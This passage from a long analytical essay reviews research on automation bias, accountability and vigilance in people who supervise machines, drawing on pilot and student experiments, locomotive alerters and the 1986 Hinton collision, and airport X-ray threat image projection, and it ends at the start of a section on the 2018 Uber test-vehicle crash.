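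The two kinds of error may have responded differently because avoiding them takes different kinds of attention. A student avoids a commission error by checking a particular gauge when the aid mentions it, but avoiding an omission error means continuing to look at all the gauges without a prompt, which is much closer to the drone overseer's job. The result is discouraging for employers who hope that a rule or a reminder will keep people watchful.

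The students who had to check were not accountable for it, because they did not expect anyone to ask whether they had done so. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a similar flight simulation. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors. What people are accountable for probably matters a good deal. An overseer accountable only for speed, for example, would have a reason to accept the aid's advice immediately.

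*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) found a benefit in a different task. In the experiment, 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountability removed this difference. Accountability may therefore help most when the aid is unreliable, although an employer whose aid is wrong 40 per cent of the time should probably replace it first.

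There are two reasons for caution about these favourable results. First, Wilkins notes that in earlier studies the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure. Some of the improvement may have come from that person's presence, and a supervisor on a night shift has nobody nearby. Second, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe accountability as a pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complicated ways. If accountability meant that, it would increase attention by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim can be tested only if accountability means having to explain oneself to somebody and researchers measure attention separately.

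### When accountability improves thinking

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and judgement, most of which did not involve machines. Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s had found some clear benefits. People who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had heard first. They were also less likely to explain a person's behaviour by character alone.

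Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helped most when people learned of it before making up their minds and didn't know the audience's views. The explanation assumes that people avoid mental effort where they can. If they know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it, and if they have already committed themselves, they are likely to look for ways to defend what they did. People who can do neither have to work out what objections a critic might raise, which makes them examine the evidence more carefully.

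In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and choice. In a review of research on accountability at work, Hall (2015) similarly notes that accountability can strengthen biases as well as weaken them, and that researchers have linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

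The drone overseer's working conditions could easily fail these tests. If the manager complains about every unnecessary landing, accountability may backfire in the way Sterz and colleagues warn of, and the overseer may even avoid looking too closely at a doubtful reading. Similarly, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, say that people who take advice from algorithms can make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what a third party prefers. Wilkins adds that an unknown audience is rare outside the laboratory, because people usually know who their managers are.

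Attention records may make this problem worse. If the drone company announces that it will review how long each overseer looked at the screen, the overseers know what will satisfy the reviewer and can keep their eyes on the screen without thinking about the flight. The company could instead pick a few moments from each shift at random and ask the overseer to explain what the drone had been doing and why they had let it continue. This review would be much harder to satisfy by habit. Lerner and Tetlock's account supports the second kind of review, since the overseer cannot prepare a single acceptable answer.

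However, their review concerns how people weigh information already in front of them. An overseer also has to keep looking for hours. Accountability can affect this only through motivation, which has a modest effect according to Sharpe and colleagues. The prospect of even a well-designed interview would probably do little to keep an operator attentive in the third hour of a watch.

### Pilots who felt accountable

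Airline pilots are a harder test than students, because checking instruments is already part of their training. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect on performance.

The researchers then looked at how the pilots described their own work. Pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other information and made fewer errors.

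An earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), presents accountability as an intervention for two groups of participants. It reports that people who perceived themselves as accountable were significantly less prone to automation bias. This result compares people who felt accountable with people who did not, rather than people whom the researchers made accountable with people whom they did not, so it does not by itself show that the intervention worked.

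Feeling accountable may well cause pilots to check their instruments more. But conscientious pilots may also tend both to feel accountable and to check, without either causing the other. Or the checking may come first, since a pilot who has spent a flight comparing readings has good reason to say afterwards that they take their duties seriously. Suppose half of a company's drone overseers are careful people who feel accountable and check everything, and the other half are careless people who do neither. Felt accountability would then predict checking perfectly, even if announcing an interview changed nobody's behaviour. The company could use the correlation to decide whom to hire, but not whether to hold interviews.

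Randomly assigning people to be accountable deals with this problem because, on average, it spreads careful and careless people evenly across both groups. The comparison then shows the effect of the announcement, but not of accountability in general, because the announcement adds to whatever accountability people already feel. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and, in a sense, their passengers, so one more interview with a researcher may add very little, even if this existing accountability is the reason they check anything at all. The experiment also cannot exclude a modest effect too small to reach significance.

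The results from pilots are therefore poor evidence that accountability is useless in aviation, but they count against the idea that an airline could make its pilots noticeably more watchful by adding another layer of review.

### A warning and a legal duty compared

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in choosing job applicants, an office task in which the law already requires people to check the machine. Nobody's life was at stake, but the experiment recorded both what people checked and what they decided. The 93 participants, nearly all students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and had up to ten minutes per job to select the best five.

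The first screen showed the dashboard's ratings. Participants could click through to an applicant's education, abilities and personality, and from there to the transcript of a conversation between the applicant and a chatbot. The researchers had built three errors into each set of ratings, none of which could be found from the first screen. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement had scores that were too high, and a third had a score that was too low because the dashboard had failed to recognise an academic title.

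All three groups received a basic description of the dashboard, and two also received further instructions. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The other read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues call this the responsibility group, but the last instruction also made its members accountable.

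| Group | Detail pages opened, first job | Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | Correct choices out of five, first and second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 8.3 | 15 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 32 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Told of their responsibility | 10.5 | 18 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased both checking measures in the table, but several others showed no significant change. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on any checking measure. Neither message led to significantly better choices, perhaps because the task was too easy. All three groups chose more than four of the five best applicants on average.

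The experiment provides weaker evidence against accountability than this contrast suggests. The responsibility group opened about two more detail pages than the control group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about four fewer to eight more. The true effect could therefore be as large as Kupfer and colleagues' estimate for the warning. They compared each message with the basic description, and finding a significant effect for the warning but not for the responsibility message does not establish that the warning works better.

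Afterwards, the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. They scored 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 for the control group. The researchers used this answer to confirm that the instruction had worked, but the statement combines a feeling, a legal reason and a claim to have checked. Only the responsibility group had just read about the law, so its members may have been repeating what they had read. The computer's records showed no clear increase in their checking. An employer who relied on such statements could easily conclude that a legal notice had made staff more attentive.

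Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the message failed because people think more carefully when they must answer for how they decided than when they must answer for the outcome. But they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, which is much closer to answering for how they decided. Their other explanation fits better. They cite Skitka's observation that people in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them anyway, so it is hard to create a group that does not feel accountable.

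Another possibility is that the legal message gave participants a reason to appear careful but no reason to suspect the dashboard. Skitka's second experiment fits this explanation. Students who only had to verify the aid did not improve significantly, but those who learned how such errors arise made fewer errors of one kind. If this is right, a company should tell drone overseers how and when the drone tends to fail before reminding them who will be held accountable for a crash.

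People who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. Yet the warning made people open more pages without measurably improving their choices. Careful people may both open more pages and read them better, in which case pushing others to open more pages would not give the same benefit. Scores were also already so high that the experiment had little room to detect an improvement.

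### Removing accountability

Wilkins tried to create a control group that expected no evaluation at all. His 40 participants played a 16-minute game in which each ran a simulated hospital alongside one run by a computer agent. They assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, and could lend staff to the agent, which tended to lend back as generously as they did. Half read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that a broken hard drive was preventing the researcher from collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to support the story.

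The participants who expected an interview lent staff 13.9 times on average, compared with 9.25 for the others. The agent treated more patients as a result (58.0 against 53.2), but the participants treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The two groups did not differ significantly in the total number of patients treated at both hospitals, in their ratings of mental demand and effort, or in their answers to the question that Wilkins had devised to measure accountability.

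Wilkins interprets the extra lending as a sign of greater engagement with the whole system. This is possible, because lending sensibly requires watching the agent's waiting room. But lending is also obviously cooperative, and people who expect questions about their strategy may want to look cooperative. Lerner and Tetlock's account predicts this kind of conformity when people think they know what an audience will approve of. If participants had watched the agent more closely, they might have lent at better moments and raised the combined total, but the total did not clearly increase. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the experiment as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a title that describes its main result more exactly than "engagement" does.

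The comparison also limits what an employer can infer, because few workplaces give people good reason to believe that nobody is recording anything. A shift that ends with an expected interview may differ much less from an ordinary shift than from one with no records at all. Wilkins's null result on the self-rating is similarly ambiguous. He suggests that people who believed there was no data may have felt more able to justify themselves, because no record could contradict them.

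Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. His sessions took about 45 minutes, and Skitka's students flew for little more than an hour. A drone overseer who is told on the first day that the company may review any shift could go years without a serious incident or a difficult question. People learn from experience that a reliable machine rarely fails, and they may learn in the same way that an employer who never asks questions will not make them explain themselves.

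## Vigilance devices in locomotive cabs

A vigilance device in a locomotive cab requires some action from the driver, either continuously or every minute or so, and stops the train if the driver fails to act. The dead man's pedal is probably the oldest machine that uses a physical action as a sign of attention. The alerter, which uses a timer, corrects some of the pedal's faults.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in a report on a 1998 occurrence, observes that shovelling coal and stopping to pick up and set off cars once demanded attention and kept train crews alert. Modern cabs are comfortable and effortless to operate, so the driver's job is now much closer to the drone overseer's.

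### How the pedal and the alerter work

*Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) describes the devices that the Canadian railway CN used in the 1980s. Its dead man's pedal was on the floor in front of the engineer, the North American term for a train driver. The engineer had to hold it down whenever the locomotive's brakes were off. If the pedal came up, a whistle sounded, and after six seconds the train braked and the engine dropped to idle. If an engineer collapsed, their foot would come off the pedal and the train would stop. The whistle gave an engineer who had only shifted position time to press the pedal again before the train braked.

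The pedal responds to weight, so it cannot distinguish an alert engineer from one who has dozed off with a foot in place. It is also uncomfortable to hold down for hours. CN began installing alerters in 1978, under the name "reset safety control". They worked as follows:

1. A timer ran for an interval of between 20 and 127 seconds, depending on the train's speed.
2. If the engineer used one of six train controls or pressed a reset button, the timer started again.
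3. If the interval ran out, a light flashed and a whistle grew louder for about 23 seconds.
4. The engineer could end the warning by using a control or pressing the button.
5. If the engineer did neither, the brakes came on automatically.

The alerter may never sound for an engineer who is busy with the controls, so it mainly interrupts those who have been inactive for a while.

The US federal rule on alerters, 49 CFR 229.140, which FindLaw reprints as it stood in January 2025, requires a working alerter on any controlling locomotive that runs faster than 25 miles per hour, apart from those under separate passenger-train rules. Moving the throttle, the brake handles, the horn or the bell can reset the timer. The rule sets the time before the alarm by a formula, with a tolerance of 10 seconds either way:

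interval in seconds = 2400 / speed in miles per hour

At 40 miles per hour, the interval is 60 seconds, and the train covers two thirds of a mile in that time. At 60 miles per hour, the interval is only 40 seconds, but the train is travelling a mile a minute and again covers two thirds of a mile. The distance is always the same because the speed cancels out (dividing by 3600 converts seconds to hours):

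distance = speed × (2400 / speed) / 3600 = 2/3 mile

Below 20 miles per hour, a fixed interval of between 110 and 130 seconds replaces the formula. A constant distance makes sense for faster trains, since signals and crossings are spread along the track and a fast train reaches the next one sooner. But the train travels more than two thirds of a mile before it brakes, because the warning also takes time. With a 23-second warning like CN's, a train at 60 miles per hour would go just over a mile between the engineer's last action and the start of braking.

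### The Hinton collision

On 8 February 1986, a CN freight train collided with a passenger train on a single track near Hinton, Alberta, killing 23 people and injuring 71. The freight train had passed a signal to slow down and prepare to stop, and then a signal to stop. It was travelling at about 59 miles per hour at impact, and nobody on either train had braked. Foisy, who led the public inquiry, found that the signals and brakes had been working.

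The engineer and the trainman in the freight train's leading locomotive both died, so Foisy had to infer how alert they had been. They had arrived at Edson late the previous evening and left early that morning. The engineer had slept for at most three and a half hours and the trainman for at most five. The trainman had also told a colleague that he felt unwell. Alison Smiley, an ergonomist who advised the inquiry, concluded from the engineer's erratic shifts over the previous month that he would have been chronically fatigued.

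Foisy thought inattention due to fatigue was the most likely explanation for the trainman's failure to apply the emergency brake. He was less sure about the engineer, who had diabetes and other serious health problems and might have suffered a heart attack or stroke. The report's overview states that fatigue contributed to the crew's errors, but its formal conclusion is only that it may have. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because a record of shifts and sleep shows that a person was probably tired, but not what they were doing as they passed a signal.

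The leading locomotive had only a dead man's pedal. The second had an alerter, but CN had an understanding with the engineers' union to put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front. The railway, the unions and the regulator had long known that engineers routinely disabled the pedals, and inspectors in 1985 had found 750 out of 5,341 inoperative. Foisy could not establish whether the pedal on the freight train was working, so the fact that it did not stop the train is no evidence that the engineer was conscious.

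He saw a strong possibility that an alerter in the leading locomotive would have prevented the collision. The distances support this view if the engineer was unconscious. At 59 miles per hour, an alerter following the later US formula, with a 23-second warning, would have applied the brakes about 64 seconds after the engineer last touched a control. If he last did so as he passed the first signal, the train would still have been some 1.6 miles from the switch where the single track began. Evidence from CN's experts implies an emergency stopping distance of little more than 0.6 miles. An automatic brake application would have taken longer to stop the train, but the margin is wide. If the engineer was awake enough to press a button, however, the alerter might have made no difference.

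### How the inquiry divided the blame

Foisy listed seven things that could have averted the collision. Four were actions by the crew, and three concerned the vigilance devices and CN's choice of leading locomotive. He concluded that human error contributed in large part to the collision, and that management shared responsibility for the conditions behind the errors.

Those conditions included long, irregular shifts that crews could not predict with certainty until about two hours beforehand. Train crews were exempt from the legal limits on working hours, and the pay system could reward long shifts. Yet CN treated each employee as the only judge of whether they were fit to work. Foisy objected that this policy in effect absolved management of any responsibility for making sure crews were rested. It made the engineer accountable for being alert, while CN controlled much of what determined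 his alertness. CN also knew about his health problems and record of rule violations but had not supervised him more closely.

Foisy did not excuse the crew on these grounds. The conductor, who was in the caboose at the rear and survived, had to radio the front of the train to confirm what the signal showed and apply the emergency brake if nobody answered. He said he called repeatedly and got no answer, but did not apply the brake because he believed the engineer had the train under control. Foisy found that this broke the rule even as the conductor understood it. He also held CN significantly responsible because it had added the words "when practicable" to the rule the year before without explaining them to crews.

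Many other CN employees told the inquiry that they would have done the same. Some pointed out that emergency braking can derail a train, but others seemed more worried about the engineer's anger and having to explain the stop to the dispatcher and management. Sterz and colleagues warn of this reluctance. A conductor could expect questions the same day for stopping a train unnecessarily, but would usually face none for letting it run.

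### Presence and attention

An engineer counts as present if they are at the controls and able to respond, and as attending only if they are also taking in the signals, the speed and the track ahead. A pedal is evidence only of presence. An alerter is better evidence of presence, since an unconscious person cannot press a button, but pressing it requires no knowledge of anything outside the cab. Sensors that detect a driver's hands on a steering wheel have the same limitation.

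Before the collision, the freight train had climbed for about an hour and 40 minutes at full throttle and roughly 20 miles per hour, and the crew had virtually nothing to do. At that speed, the US formula gives an alerter interval of 120 seconds, so an engineer who wasn't otherwise touching the controls would have had to reset the alerter about 50 times during the climb. An action repeated so often can easily become automatic, and a drowsy engineer might keep doing it while noticing very little.

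Even an engineer who never responds out of habit can miss a signal between alarms. The first signal at Hinton came into view about 2,400 feet before the train reached it, but the train could travel two thirds of a mile (3,520 feet) between a timer reset and the next alarm. An engineer could adjust the throttle, stop paying attention before the signal appeared, and pass it before the alarm sounded. The timer also runs at the same rate whether the next signal is green or red.

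Justia's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a copy of a US federal notice, describes a collision in which the alerter probably did not have time to sound in the final moments. At the train's speed of 45 miles per hour, the alerter sounds 53 seconds after its last reset. The train crashed 44 seconds after the end of an automatic horn sequence that probably reset the timer, nine seconds before the alarm was due.

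There were also two periods during the horn sequence when the alerter could have sounded. The evidence did not rule out that the engineer had been resetting it by hand, and so responding to the device without preventing the collision. Alternatively, the automatic horn may have been resetting the timer, so that the locomotive's own activity was registered as the engineer's. In either case, the alerter's silence would not have shown that the engineer was watching the track. The collision does not establish how often engineers respond to alerters while drowsy, but it shows why investigators need to know what caused each reset.

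A response is better evidence of attention if nobody can give it correctly without looking. The conductor's radio call was this kind of check, because the crew in front had to read the signal to confirm it. The silence the conductor described was a strong warning, but the check could stop the train only if he acted on that warning.

Foisy also wanted dispatchers to tell crews by radio where they would meet other trains. The railways objected that crews would come to rely on these messages and watch the signals less. Foisy dismissed this risk as extremely remote, partly because every engineer who testified said the messages would do no harm. He probably gave their assurances too much weight, because the students' reports of their own effort in Skitka's experiment did not reveal their omission errors. The messages might still have been worthwhile, since they would have given a tired crew another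 chance to notice an oncoming train.

Another Canadian railway, CP Rail, tested attention more directly. Its supervisors sometimes set signals to red unexpectedly, taking care not to create a hazard, and watched whether the crew responded. Afterwards they told the crew about the test and its result. CN relied on supervisors who rode in the cab and on radar checks that engineers usually knew about, and it admitted that riding along did not reveal deliberate rule-breaking. Foisy urged CN to adopt CP's approach. The tests measure whether crews respond to signals, and they give crews reason to believe they will have to account for an ordinary shift. But Foisy based his confidence that the tests improved respect for the rules largely on a CP manager's testimony, without comparing accident rates.

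Foisy considered systems that enforce signals superior to any check on alertness. Such a system would have detected that the freight train was speeding, was not slowing after the first signal, and could not stop in time for the second. It would then have braked the train whether the engineer was asleep, ill, or awake and mistaken. CustomsMobile's *Automated monitoring*, a reprint of the US rule for passenger trains, reflects a similar view of vigilance devices. It generally requires an alerter or dead man's control on trains running where no equipment repeats the signals in the cab or controls or stops the train automatically.

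## Test images in airport X-ray screening

CP Rail used surprise red signals to test whether crews responded to what they were supposed to watch for. Airports run a similar test on screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage, often enough to give each screener a score. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reacts. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

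### How the test works

At a checkpoint for cabin baggage, a test runs as follows:

1. The software selects a bag and inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned object at a random position.
2. The screener examines the picture and presses a button if anything looks suspicious.
3. A message tells the screener whether they found or missed a test image. If they pressed the button for an ordinary bag, the message tells them that it contained no test image.
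4. After finding a test image, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If there was no test image, staff search the suspicious bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives.

Screeners of hold baggage often work away from the passengers and their bags, so the software can show them stored images of whole bags, some with bombs and some without.

The January 2020 version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prohibited any hint that a test image was coming. It also required screeners to log in with a unique identifier and required the system to be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. An airport therefore has a record of how well each screener detects test images, whereas a locomotive alerter records only that somebody pressed a button.

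### Hit rate and sensitivity

A screener's hit rate is the percentage of threats they respond to, and their false-alarm rate is the percentage of harmless bags they respond to. Someone who responds to every bag has a perfect hit rate but does nothing to distinguish threats from harmless bags.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell threats from harmless bags from their readiness to call something a threat. It assumes that every bag arouses some level of suspicion, and that the levels for harmless bags and for threats form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is how suspicious a screener must be before pressing the button, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

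d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 0.842 for 80 per cent, −1.036 for 15 per cent and −2.054 for 2 per cent. Two screeners with the same hit rate can then differ considerably:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
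| Screener B | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Out of 1,000 harmless bags, A stops 20 and B stops 150. If B raised their criterion until they stopped only 20, their hit rate would fall to 43 per cent.

Airports usually cannot compare a cabin screener's hit rate with their false alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin screeners and found that some never pressed the button on a bag without a test image, while one pressed it on 19 per cent of such bags. Not all of these presses were false alarms, because screeners also press the button for real knives and oversized bottles of liquid, and the system counts these presses in the same way. Airports therefore use the hit rate alone, and a screener worried about their score can improve it by stopping more bags. This may catch a few more weapons without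 making the screener better at recognising them.

### How many test images a score needs

Suppose an airport retrains anyone who scores below 75 per cent, and a screener would find 80 per cent of test images in the long run. If all the images are equally difficult, the screener has nearly a one in five chance of falling below the threshold after 50 images through bad luck. After 200 images, the chance is about one in 30.

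Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million responses to test images by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. To do this, they repeatedly split each person's results into two random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

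new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the initial reliability and k is the factor by which the number of images increases. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.70. Doubling the number of images would give a reliability of 2 × 0.70 / 1.70, or 0.82.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few, last half-year |
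|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 sufficient for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Over the whole study, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 test images per screener every half-year. The airport inserted test images into 2.9 per cent of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 7,400 bags to see 214. A drone company that wanted equally reliable scores might have to simulate about 200 faults for each overseer every six months.

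The airport needed more images by the end because the average hit rate had risen above 90 per cent. With nearly everyone close to the maximum, chance accounted for more of the remaining differences. The scores therefore ranked screeners less reliably, even though the measurement error in each score had shrunk. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent. They could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

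### Why screeners miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this to a shift in response tendency, which corresponds to a higher criterion. A screener who has passed thousands of harmless bags needs stronger evidence to judge the next one dangerous. If a screener's criterion rose from 0.61 to 1.2 while their sensitivity stayed the same, their hit rate would fall from 80 to 60 per cent and their false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent. A camera might still show them studying the screen as closely as before.

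Test images are meant to counter this shift as well as to measure detection. Real bombs almost never appear at a checkpoint, but with test images at a rate of 2.9 per cent, a screener sees a bomb, a weapon or another banned object in about one bag in 35. The resulting scores measure how screeners perform while the tests are running, so if the airport turned the software off, screeners would probably find fewer real weapons than their scores suggest.

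This benefit depends on real and inserted threats looking alike. If screeners can tell them apart, real threats will seem as rare to them as ever. Another risk is that a screener may wrongly conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when the feedback message says it contained no test image. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, in which airport staff or recruits try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

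### Time on task and breaks

The European Commission also says that screeners should normally spend no more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images of cabin baggage, followed by at least 10 minutes without images. The limit applies only while bags arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Sharpe and colleagues cite rapid declines in performance in other monitoring jobs, which gives the rule some support. But those jobs may be a poor guide to baggage screening, where screeners must make a decision about a new image every few seconds. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions practical.

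Test images can help show whether screeners become less alert during a session only if researchers combine many sessions. A screener who inspects 100 bags in 20 minutes will see about three test images, far too few to show whether they were less alert at the end. The score therefore describes a person's detection over several months. If a screener misses a real knife in the 18th minute, the score cannot show whether they were tired at that moment, but a record of their gaze might be more informative.

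### Screeners and explosives detectors

Many checkpoints use detectors that mark areas of an X-ray image where there may be explosives. At some airports, the screener then decides from the image whether the alarm is correct. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested the effects of miscues, in which a detector marks something harmless in a bag that has a gun or knife elsewhere.

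They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99, after excluding people with incomplete data or unusually low detection rates. Each screener inspected 534 bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and had 15 seconds for each bag. In every group, the detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, but the wrong alarms fell on different bags:

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with a gun | Miscues on bags with a knife |
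|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Both groups that received miscues found fewer knives than the group with only false alarms, a difference Huegli and colleagues put at about 8 per cent. Guns are easier to see, and only the group with both miscues and false alarms found significantly fewer of them. All three groups found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs.

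Screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. Only half of the knife bags in the miscue group had a miscue, so the drop in detection on those bags may have been about twice the average. But the number of miscues cannot be the whole explanation, because the group with both kinds of error had half as many miscues and did not find more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscue group adapted. In that group, a wrong alarm always meant a weapon was somewhere else in the bag, so screeners may have learned to keep looking.

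Screeners rejected most of the wrong alarms, so they were not simply accepting whatever the detector marked. In the complacency experiments, people neglected a machine that usually worked, but here checking the machine's output may have drawn attention away from the rest of the bag. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so an airport that timed its screeners would not have noticed the problem. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a further search, while screeners continue to inspect the images for weapons and bombs. If an airport instead asks screeners to resolve alarms on screen, it shares responsibility for the knives they miss as a result.

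The study involved one airport, and 24 per cent of the bags contained a threat. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer.

The rarity of bombs also affects how screeners treat alarms. If only one bag in a million contains a bomb, a detector that gives false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless bags will produce about 90,000 false alarms in those million bags. Screeners may learn to ignore the alarms, and also to assume that a bag without an alarm is safe. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, observed both habits when 100 screeners looked for bombs hidden in electronic devices. When the devices were inside bags, the screeners ignored many alarms and missed most of the bombs that the detector had not marked.

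*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) compared people's use of an automated aid with several mathematical models. The aid, which was right 93 per cent of the time, helped participants search for knives. Participants' results came closest to the least efficient model, in which a person defers to the aid on a random half of the bags. Changing when the aid gave its advice, or how common knives were, made little difference.

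*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, suggests that the best form of alarm depends on how accurate the aid is. It measured sensitivity (d') with a two-level alarm, which labelled each bag "danger" or "safe", and a four-level alarm, which graded the risk. With the two-level alarm, sensitivity rose steadily as the aid's accuracy increased from 70 to 90 per cent. With the four-level alarm, it rose between 70 and 80 per cent but fell at 90, perhaps because intermediate warnings made people hesitate over advice that was usually right. But the analysis covered only 18 people, with a different six at each level of accuracy, so the fall may reflect who was in the 90 per cent group.

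The same study included a design in which the aid cleared "safe" bags by itself and showed people only the "danger" ones. Participants were most willing to rely on this design when the aid was 90 per cent accurate. An operator who never sees a bag cannot notice a weapon in it, so the operator's attention has no bearing on whether they should be held accountable for that bag.

### Do the scores reflect the work?

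Screeners have long complained that some test images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun apparently passing through the heel of a shoe or lying in plain view on a purse. They found such faults in 65 per cent of images with a weapon inserted among loose items in a tray, but in 8 per cent of those with a weapon inserted into a bag.

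These figures probably overstate how often screeners recognise a test at work. The participants knew that every picture was a test image, had time to study it, and could press a button to show where the weapon was. Still, a screener who learns to look for badly placed guns could score well without getting better at finding carefully hidden ones.

Another possible problem is that screeners learn to recognise the test objects. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of two image libraries contained about 250 objects, shown from four angles. The average screener saw 345 test images every six months, about half from each library, and so would have seen each object roughly 1.4 times a year. That is not often, but distinctive objects might become recognisable over several years.

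Comparisons with covert tests provide the best evidence that the scores measure more than skill at the test. Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 covert tests of cabin baggage with the scores of the screeners involved. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the real item. That would raise a screener's chance of finding it from 79 per cent, the average in these tests, to about 85 per cent. The size of the sample is important because a much smaller earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

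Test-image scores help distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners found more test images than real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90 per cent will probably not find 90 per cent of actual threats. Test images also assess only X-ray inspection, whereas covert tests can include hand searches and pat-downs.

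### Training, certification and discipline

At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image-interpretation test before they can screen bags again. Buser and colleagues report that some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. As with attention sensors, a score too uncertain to justify a penalty may still justify retraining, since a competent screener who had bad luck with the images can show their ability on the interpretation test. In the last six months of the Buser study, 82 per cent of screeners had not seen even the recommended minimum number of images.

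The scores also matter when a screener misses a real weapon. A hit rate of 90 per cent means missing one test image in ten, so an employer should expect even a good screener to miss one occasionally. If the employer finds that risk unacceptable, it needs a second check on the bags, since punishing the screener who happened to miss one will not make the next screener perfect.

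## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while driving itself, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing the driving software, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, so investigators could determine where she was looking and when, to within about a second, whereas Foisy had to infer the Hinton crew's alertness from their shifts and sleep.

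The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

### The operator's job

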